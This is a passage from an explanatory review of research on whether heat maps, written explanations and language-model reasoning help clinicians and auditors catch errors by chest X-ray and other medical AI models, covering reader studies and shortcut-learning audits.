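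Even the refitted version didn't clearly help. The gain was 0.009, with an interval that included zero and went no higher than 0.024. A hospital could also refit the detector only after radiologists had labelled a set of its own X-rays, which removes much of the appeal of a warning meant to work without labels.

In practical terms, suppose the Hanoi hospitals could act on only half of the convolutional network's 1,160 flags. The study gives the false shares, and the counts follow from them:

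| Flags kept | Number | Wrong | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,160 | 656 | 0.566 |
| Half with the highest confidence | 580 | about 244 | 0.421 |
| Half with the highest enrichment | 580 | about 292 | 0.503 |

A random half of the flags would contain about 328 wrong ones. Choosing the half by confidence avoids 84 of these, and choosing it by enrichment avoids 36. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag: 64.8% of the chosen flags were wrong, compared with 63.6% of all flags.

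Confidence isn't a great filter either. The more confident half of the flags is still wrong 42% of the time, and if the hospitals ignored the other half, they would lose about 168 correct flags. Confidence is better used to decide which flags a radiologist should check most carefully than which ones to discard.

### Why the map repeats the score

For convolutional networks that average their feature maps, simple algebra explains part of this result. Write wₖ for the learned weight of feature map Aₖ and b for the constant, and the class score is:

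score = b + Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ)

With 100 cells in the grid, the average is the sum of the cells divided by 100. If any cell of Aₖ rises by 1, the score rises by wₖ/100, no matter which cell it is. That is exactly the gradient that Grad-CAM computes, so Grad-CAM's weight for the feature map is aₖ = wₖ/100. Putting this into the formula and changing the order of addition gives:

score − b = Σₖ aₖ × (sum of Aₖ over all cells) = sum over all cells of (Σₖ aₖAₖ)

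The last bracket is one cell of the heat map before ReLU, so the full map sums to the score minus its constant. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced this full map as the class activation map, and Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM reduces to it in networks of this design. Chapagai and colleagues computed the map both ways for eight X-rays, and the results differed by less than 0.00002 on maps that peaked at about 31.

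Suppose the network mistakes a skin fold for consolidation. The fold raises some cells of a feature map, and those cells raise the heat map and the score by the same amount. A doctor who sees a high score and then a bright patch has seen the same evidence twice, and the agreement between them doesn't show whether the network read the image correctly.

A heat map could still expose a wrong prediction by highlighting something irrelevant, such as a printed word. The algebra doesn't rule this out, because the score contains no information about where the evidence lies. A patch over the lung and an equally strong patch over a printed word contribute equally to the score. Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence (at most 0.15 in either direction). The map could therefore have carried extra information about errors, but measurement was needed to check this, and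 it showed that the map carried very little.

The reason seems to be that false alarms rarely come from an obviously implausible part of the X-ray. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to X-rays from the same Vietnamese collection in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* When their models named the wrong disease, the maps still highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would predict. A clinician who checked the highlighted area could therefore think it confirmed the wrong diagnosis.

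The algebra doesn't apply to the transformer, which doesn't average its last layer this way. Its Grad-CAM maps were also poor, often close to uniform. But LIME and SHAP did no better at separating its correct flags from its wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544.

### Findings that the model misses

A heat map that comes with a flag can't help when the model wrongly fails to raise one. With the thresholds from NIH, the convolutional network caught about 1 of the 121 cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, and the transformer caught none. Both models still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, so the problem was the thresholds. Resetting them on a sample of local X-rays would probably help these patients more than any heat map.

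A system could also compute maps for findings it did not flag. Among these, the convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. Enrichment therefore had an AUROC of 0.221 in Hanoi, which is as informative as 0.779 once the order is reversed. The network had detected evidence in the chest that fell just short of the threshold. Confidence mostly captures this already, because these missed findings have scores close to the threshold, and confidence had an AUROC of 0.842 in Hanoi.

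After the team refitted the detector on local cases, enrichment did help with missed findings, adding 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. This is the best result for maps in the study, but it doesn't support the usual way of reading them, because a map centred on the chest was a reason to doubt a negative result from the model.

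### Other ways of using an explanation

Enrichment is a crude summary because it scores a patch over the diseased lung the same as a patch over the healthy one. A radiologist compares the patch with the film underneath and with what the named disease should look like. Radiologists can quite possibly learn more from a map than enrichment shows, although they can also see things in it that aren't there.

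Some studies have got more information from explanations. In *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*, Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023) studied a commercial system that looks for limb fractures in animals. They cut out the area that Grad-CAM highlighted and had a second model sort the cut-outs into six groups. Some groups contained mostly senseless predictions, such as ones based on a zoomed-out view of the whole image. The original system was right in 76.8% of its positive calls, compared with more than 91% in the groups that the team kept.

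This is a large improvement, and it suggests that what the patch covers matters more than where it is. But Tersol Montserrat and colleagues, whose employer sells the system, didn't compare their method with the model's confidence. A second model might have caught the same errors from the whole X-ray, without a heat map. The researchers also have to redo the grouping by hand whenever they retrain the original model.

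*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) made a fairer comparison, using language models that answer questions about a passage of text. Ye and Durrett trained a small program on 500 labelled examples to predict whether each answer was right. One version used the model's confidence and simple features of the text, and another also used LIME explanations. On passages with an added misleading sentence, the explanations raised the program's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.3%. On two ordinary datasets, they raised it by about one percentage point.

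The contrast makes sense because a planted sentence gives the error a recognisable location, much like a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Ye and Durrett's result fits with the view that explanations can expose an unusual source of evidence but are little help in finding ordinary mistakes. The size of an explanation, as well as its location, may help to detect errors. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), size alone detected wrong predictions on handwritten digits and traffic signs about as well as confidence did. Nobody seems to have repeated this on X-rays from a new hospital.

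The study has other limitations. Some of the "false" flags at NIH were probably real findings that the labelling software had missed. Chapagai and colleagues tested research models, and a commercial product with fewer and stranger errors might produce more revealing maps. Stanford supplied only 480 flags for the convolutional network, so the estimates there are fairly imprecise. However, the two external sites had labels from panels of radiologists, and enrichment did no better at Stanford than at NIH.

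### A study with radiologists

Chapagai and colleagues didn't test any readers, so their results cannot show what a radiologist would do with the maps. Two other studies have designs that come close to what such a test needs. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence before and after seeing the AI's output. But they saw the model's confidence and the Grad-CAM map together, so the study cannot separate their effects. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded eye images without AI, then with a prediction and its confidence, and then with boxes around the evidence as well, which separates the effect of the boxes from that of the confidence.

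The confidence score also needs testing with clinicians, because a score that ranks errors well may still do little to help them. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, a low confidence score made clinicians less likely to agree with the AI but didn't significantly change their performance.

A decisive study would test a product that hospitals buy on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, and would include many wrong flags. Radiologists would first read each X-ray without the model's output. They would then see the flag in one of four forms, assigned at random: by itself, with the model's confidence, with the confidence and the real heat map, or with the confidence and a heat map taken from another patient with the same flag. They would rate how likely each flag was to be correct, from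 0 to 100.

The researchers could then compute the AUROC for the radiologists' ratings, as they did for enrichment. If the real maps help people spot errors, the AUROC should be higher with them than with confidence alone or with borrowed maps. But suppose it stays at 0.75 in all three groups, while the average rating of *wrong* flags rises from 40 without a map to 55 with one. The maps would then have made the radiologists more confident in the model's mistakes without making them better at recognising those mistakes, which is what the critics mean by false reassurance.

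## How clinicians act on explanations of right and wrong advice

A doctor who gets a prediction from a model can make two mistakes: overruling it when it is right, and following it when it is wrong. An explanation can make one mistake rarer and the other more common, and average accuracy will not show this. In this invented example, a model is right about 80 of 100 patients:

| | Doctor right with prediction alone | Doctor right with explanation |
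|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 patients) | 68 | 76 |
| Model wrong (20 patients) | 10 | 6 |
| All 100 patients | 78 | 82 |

The average rises by 4 points, so a paper could truthfully report that the explanation made doctors more accurate. But the doctors now accept 14 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. They have simply become more inclined to agree with the model, which helps as long as the model is usually right. Suppose the same system is right about only 60 patients in 100 at another hospital. If the doctors there react the same way, they will be right about 71 patients without the explanation and 69 with it.

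To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need separate figures for right and wrong advice. Some experiments can't produce the second figure. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested annotations on X-rays but gave participants only accurate advice, so it couldn't show whether the annotations helped them notice errors.

### Biased models with revealing maps

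Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states could spot a faulty model. The participants read nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

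Two of the cases came without a model, which put the clinicians' unaided accuracy at 73.0%. Three came with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. The biased model's maps pointed at irrelevant areas, so a clinician who looked at them critically could have noticed that something was wrong. The changes from unaided accuracy, in percentage points, were:

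| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps offset about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or helped a little. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better with no model.

The biased predictions misled clinicians, and the maps didn't prevent this. That weakens the defenders' case, since even many critics accept that a map highlighting an irrelevant area should make a clinician suspicious. But the result doesn't support the critics' strongest claim either, because clinicians who saw the biased predictions with maps did no worse than those who saw the predictions alone.

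### Radiologists who agreed with the model more often

Hatherley and colleagues rely on a more encouraging experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All the radiologists saw the model's score, from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw a heat map. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased X-rays a reader catches and the share of healthy ones the reader clears. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both.

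Radiologists with and without maps both caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from healthy patients. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without maps and about 77% with them. This benefits patients, since a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan.

Defenders usually promise a different benefit, though. Radiologists with heat maps followed the model more often when it was right (82.1% against 72.4% without maps), but they also overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%). The invented table shows the same pattern. Without maps, the radiologists were less accurate than the model alone, which was 82.2% accurate, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more. In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues say that experts with heat maps were also more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but their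 figures show this only for a separate experiment with factory workers.

The drop in overruling could easily be chance. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it, and the model's accuracy figures imply that it made only five errors on the 50 X-rays (two missed lesions and three false alarms). Even if the drop is real, the maps might be worth using. If these rates held for other models, the maps would increase the number of correct answers unless the model was wrong about more than 58% of X-rays. But this calculation gives a missed lesion and an unnecessary scan the same weight, though they aren't equally bad.

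The factory experiment had much better results. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. With heat maps, workers followed 98.6% of the right predictions, compared with 93.5% without them, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. Both differences were statistically significant.

One likely reason is that a circuit board has a correct design. The heat maps marked deviations from a faultless board, and a worker who checked a marked area could see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who checks a marked area sees a faint shadow and still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

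### What differs between the experiments

In a third experiment, reported in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed 31 medical geneticists facial photographs of 18 children and young people, each with one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists chose a diagnosis, then saw the model's prediction and chose again. Thirteen of them also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The team had picked the photographs so that the model was wrong about a third of them.

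Here is how much a heat map changed the share of correct decisions in each experiment, compared with the prediction or score alone:

| Participants | Right or ordinary advice | Wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians in 13 US states | +1.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | +9.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Geneticists (Sümer and colleagues) | −4.4 points | +0.8 points |
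| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | +5.1 points | +10.5 points |

None of the three clinical experiments shows clear improvement or clear harm when the advice was wrong. The only well-supported clinical effect in the table is that radiologists followed correct predictions more often.

Part of the variation probably comes from how often the model was wrong. It erred on one in ten of the radiologists' X-rays, while half of the advice given to the hospital clinicians came from a biased model. People who often get bad advice may stop trusting the model and its maps altogether. Senoner and colleagues suggest this as one reason an earlier experiment that included biased explanations found a gain of only 1.5 points. If they are right, their own result applies to a model that works well, and a hospital where the model works badly should expect less benefit from the maps.

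Poor maps could also be to blame. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for right and wrong flags can be almost equally concentrated on the chest. But better maps may not be enough. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms with no, partial or extensive explanation. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the explanations weren't subject to the weaknesses of Grad-CAM. Ud Din and colleagues report that the experiment covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and that neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on the incorrect suggestions.

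Clinicians may also hardly look at the explanation when they need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a sometimes unsafe AI recommendation next to four explanations, and could change their doses.

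The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. The averages per explanation were 94 and 75, but with only 19 physicians, the study could neither confirm nor rule out a real difference. It therefore gives no good evidence that physicians turn to explanations more when advice is dangerous, though it doesn't show that they ignore them. The physicians saw four explanations at once, including similar training cases and feature rankings, and none were heat maps.

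The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at each explanation. This raises doubts about the many studies that evaluate explanations by asking people whether they liked them.

### Trust and safety in 51 studies

The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows how common such studies are. It sorted the results of studies with medical professionals by what the researchers had measured, including "safety", which means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

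| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually made clinicians trust the system more. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether that trust was deserved, and their results were split, with two successes. These six studies were small and tested different explanations, so they can't establish an overall success rate.

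The individual studies reflect worse on heat maps than the totals do. Neither of the two successes used an ordinary heat map. One gave 10 clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases. Of the two failures, one found that 10 clinicians complied with the model 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified, though the compliance rate alone isn't enough to tell how often they would have complied without an explanation. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as they were given more explanatory detail, including maps of the tumour's location.

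The 23 favourable results on diagnostic decisions are weaker support for explanations than they appear, because some of them compare clinicians who had a model and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Most of the studies are also very small, with no more than 10 clinicians in 33 of the 51, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

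A second review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), was not limited to imaging and found less favorable results. Of the 13 studies it counted that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

Trust can also rise with little change in accuracy. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the reasons. Junior clinicians became more accurate with it. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but their confidence also rose. This could be harmless, since senior clinicians who were already choosing good doses may have been right to feel more confident.

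The way the team made the explanations is more worrying. Three experts reviewed them, and the engineers kept adding constraints to the explanation algorithm until the experts agreed that the results matched medical common sense. These constraints don't change the model that picks the dose. If that model relied on something absurd, they could hide it, and the clinician would see sensible reasons next to a bad dose.

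### Maps that changed nothing, or lowered confidence

The more careful studies of heat maps more often find no effect than false reassurance. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the maps prompted were for the worse.

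In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays of real patients for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. The maps might still have made them more confident in diagnoses they had already made, which a count of changed diagnoses would miss. Another study in the review followed a system in real use at three centres and did report a significant improvement in diagnosis.

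Radiologists sometimes reject maps because the highlighted areas are not the ones they need to see. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) tested maps on suspicious breast findings. The maps mainly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking at the lesion itself. They judged the map alone to be the least useful form of help, and it did not improve their accuracy. Showing the map together with the model's stated certainty improved accuracy by 2.8%, and the certainty had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis.

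Seven radiologists in another study similarly found a model's maps of diseased muscle short on anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. The study, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), compared the maps with a senior radiologist's outlines on five scans. Agreement was low, at about 0.30 and 0.39 out of 1 on two measures of overlap, although on the second measure the maps still did better than five of the seven radiologists, who had marked the same scans. The maps were apparently not very faithful to the model either, since blurring the most highlighted areas first affected its output barely more than blurring the least highlighted ones first.

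There is some evidence of the effect defenders hope for. Sümer and colleagues asked the geneticists to rate their confidence on a scale from −2 to 2. After a wrong prediction, confidence fell by 0.154 with maps and 0.056 without them. After a right one, it rose by 0.409 with maps and 0.296 without. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also mentions two studies in which clinicians' trust fell when the system explained incorrect advice.

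But the geneticists' doubts did not improve their answers. Both groups lost about one correct answer in five when the predictions were wrong, whether or not they saw maps. More than a third of the usefulness ratings for the maps were the lowest possible. People who dislike an explanation this much are unlikely to be falsely reassured by it or to use it to catch an error.

### Whether clinicians read their own reasons into a map

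Most of the harm in these experiments comes from clinicians' general over-reliance on the model, which occurs even without an explanation. The hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased model's predictions without a map. The critics make a more specific claim, that when a map doesn't give a reason for the prediction, clinicians supply one themselves.

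Researchers could test this by showing two groups of doctors the same X-ray with the same map. They would tell one group that the patient has a fever and the other that he has swollen ankles, then ask both what they think the model detected. If the first group answered "consolidation" and the second "fluid from heart failure", the doctors must have supplied the answer themselves. None of the experiments described here did this, and there is little direct evidence for the claim.

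*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how clinicians act on explanations of right and wrong advice. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: an AI model's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

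Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure whether an explanation is true of the patient, whereas faithfulness is whether it is true of the model. A map can therefore score well even when the advice is wrong, for example if it marks an abnormal area but the advice names the wrong cause.

The participants did respond to the quality of the maps. A clinically poor map next to wrong advice helped them notice the error. When a good map came with wrong advice, or a poor map with right advice, the participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. So they treated a good map as evidence for the diagnosis, as the critics predict.

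However, nobody asked the participants what they thought the model had detected. A participant who noticed that the patch lay on a real abnormality had learned something true about the X-ray, and may have given that fact too much weight without inventing a reason for the model's advice. The result is therefore better evidence for the warning about plausible explanations than for the claim that people read their own reasons into them.

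Interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancer on PET-CT scans are just as ambiguous. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), one type of explanation increased radiologists' confidence when it agreed with what they had already observed and reduced it when it revealed an error by the system. Confirmation bias would explain the increase, but so would competent checking. The decrease suggests that at least some of the radiologists were checking.

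There is better evidence that clinicians overestimate how well they understand explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study that tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of output from explanation methods. The ophthalmologists often understood the output less well than they thought. This fits what Babic and colleagues call ersatz understanding, although misreading a chart is different from projecting a diagnosis onto it.

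The clearest example of someone reading more into a map than it shows comes from the experiment by Sümer and colleagues. The model had correctly identified Noonan syndrome in a photograph of a child. A clinical expert on the team later commented that the map "helps emphasize the downslanting palpebral fissures", the slant of the eyes that is a classic sign of the syndrome. But the map had only marked the eye region. The expert inferred the slant, and nobody checked whether the network had used it. The expert was certainly right about the child and may well have been right about the network, which is why this habit is so hard to notice in oneself.

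### Written explanations

A written explanation such as "consolidation in the right lower lung" names a finding, so the doctor doesn't have to guess what a highlighted patch on a heat map stands for. But the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

The text generator that Kayser and colleagues used shows how this can happen. They trained it on sentences from real radiology reports in which a radiologist linked a finding to the evidence for it. The network first predicts a label. The generator then uses this label and the image features to write the kind of sentence a radiologist might have written in support of the label. If the label is wrong, the generator still writes a fluent argument for it.

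When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a text explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. If the text was clinically sound, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than when they saw no explanation. These differences were significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple comparisons.

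These effects do not appear in average accuracy across all cases, which did not differ significantly between the four conditions. This is because the text also made participants more willing to accept right advice that came with a poor explanation.

In a survey at the end, the doctors on average ranked the system with written explanations first and the one with heat maps last, behind the system with no explanation. They estimated that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the same network made all the predictions. A hospital that chose between these systems by asking its doctors would probably buy the text system, which misled doctors the most when it was wrong.

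When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, participants given both text and a map were 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those given a map alone. Perhaps the map showed them where on the X-ray they could check the text explanation. They also spent longer on each case than participants given no explanation (43.1 seconds against 36.0), but those given text alone took almost as long (42.8 seconds), so the extra time can't fully explain the higher accuracy.

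### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Doctors increasingly use large language models for diagnosis, and these models can write much longer explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanation formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis as free text. One group had no help. The others had help from GPT-4, now an old model, which gave them either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

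A model writes its chain of thought before giving its answer, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, but it raises the same worry. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, and that they can sound convincing while containing errors.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those with no help.

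But the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 in the plain one, and one case can change a group's average by up to 5 points. Some of the 7.2 points may therefore come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the explanations.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this by keeping only the cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was:

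| Help from GPT-4 | Radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 89.6% |
| Five diagnoses with short justifications | 95.8% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

The reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and the list of five, which had looked nearly useless, now had the highest score. The reasoning may still help, however. The percentages and group sizes are consistent with a set of only eight cases, too few to detect a modest benefit, and the team points out that the matching removes cases in which the help made a larger difference. In a separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the plain format.

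Another adjustment, for how long the radiologists took and how long the texts were, reduced the headline advantage over no help from 12.2 points to 4.6. There is probably some benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

Spitzer and colleagues believe step-by-step reasoning works by helping radiologists judge whether the model is right. This looks plausible when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. The team suggests that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

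However, the advantage disappears in comparison with the plain format, which is the fairer comparison. Radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases, about as often as those who could read the reasoning behind it. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could raise their accuracy just by making them agree with GPT-4 more often.

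When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was faulty. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was faulty.

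## Whether explanations help developers and auditors find faulty models

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, developers and auditors can compare many maps and test their guesses about a model. Even critics such as Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with this work. But auditors combine explanations with other tests, and they often find the fault through the other tests.

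### What many maps can show

A bright corner in one heat map is weak evidence of a faulty model. If a map on a 7-by-7 grid were pure noise, its brightest cell would be in the top-left corner about once in 49 times. Across the maps for 200 flagged X-rays, noise would put the brightest cell there about four times. If an auditor finds it there in 40 maps, chance is not a credible explanation, and the auditor can check what those 40 films have in common, which might be the metal letter that marks the patient's left side.

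The pattern could still come from the explanation method rather than the model. A metal letter has sharp edges, and some methods highlight sharp edges whatever the model has learned. Looking at more maps doesn't help, because the same error would appear in each one. To find out, the auditor has to remove the letter from the image and see whether the model's score changes.

### An audit of COVID-19 models

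In 2020, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. One training set combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with the NIH Clinical Center's X-rays of patients without the disease. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letters on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

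DeGrave and colleagues began their audit by retesting the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, in Spain, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better, and the loss remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologists had noted signs of COVID-19. The team could tell from the retest alone, without using explanations, that the networks were unreliable, but not why.

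The team then generated saliency maps, using a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the single black baseline with many real X-rays. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters, the edges of the image, or arrows drawn on a published figure. The maps gave the team a list of features the model might be wrongly relying on. Some of these features could be found without saliency maps, because the differences in letters and borders were also visible when the team averaged all the images in each collection.

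The maps also highlighted a less obvious cue, the shoulders, in COVID-19 films but not in the others. The maps didn't reveal why, but the team saw that COVID-19 films tended to show the shoulders right at the top edge and guessed that the networks were relying on shoulders in the upper corners.

To test these suspicions, the team edited the films and measured the change in the log-odds of COVID-19. For comparison, they also made 1,000 random edits of the same size, much as Jaheen later did with mammograms. The last column follows from the p-values they report:

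| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from a COVID-19 film pasted into a negative film | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Letter from a negative film pasted into a COVID-19 film | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative film moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

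The edits confirmed the suspicion, which the maps alone could not have done. These figures come from individual films, so they show that a letter can change the result but not how often it does.

The shoulder result also shows why a retest isn't always enough. Patients' positions differed between COVID-19 and other films in the Spanish collections as well, so some of the accuracy the networks kept there may have come from this shortcut and would still count as success in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may not detect a badly behaved model, and that hospitals should treat explainable AI as a prerequisite for using a model. The shoulder result is good evidence for the first conclusion, but it supports the second only if auditors also edit the images, since the maps alone established nothing about the shoulders.

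### Shortcuts that leave no bright spot

A letter or a shoulder has a location, but many shortcuts don't. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They measured its AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without:

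| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network, new X-rays from both training hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Ranking X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the image | 0.861 |
| Network, Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network, NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network, hospitals in Indiana | 0.815 |

The network looks excellent when all hospitals are scored together, but its AUROC falls sharply when each is scored separately, because recognising the hospital no longer helps. This subgroup test needs only a column with the hospital's name.

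Zech and colleagues then confirmed the cause by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the training X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH were pneumonia cases, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana.

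Heat maps added less. The team trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films. When the team divided each film in a sample of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map of this evidence would be warm across most of the image. The team had to subtract the average from each map before the metal letters stood out. An auditor who saw only those processed maps might cover the letter and consider the model repaired, although dozens of other regions would still identify the hospital. The pneumonia network may have used fewer of these clues than the hospital network, but all of them were available to it.

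Another network could tell images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy. The emergency department had scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

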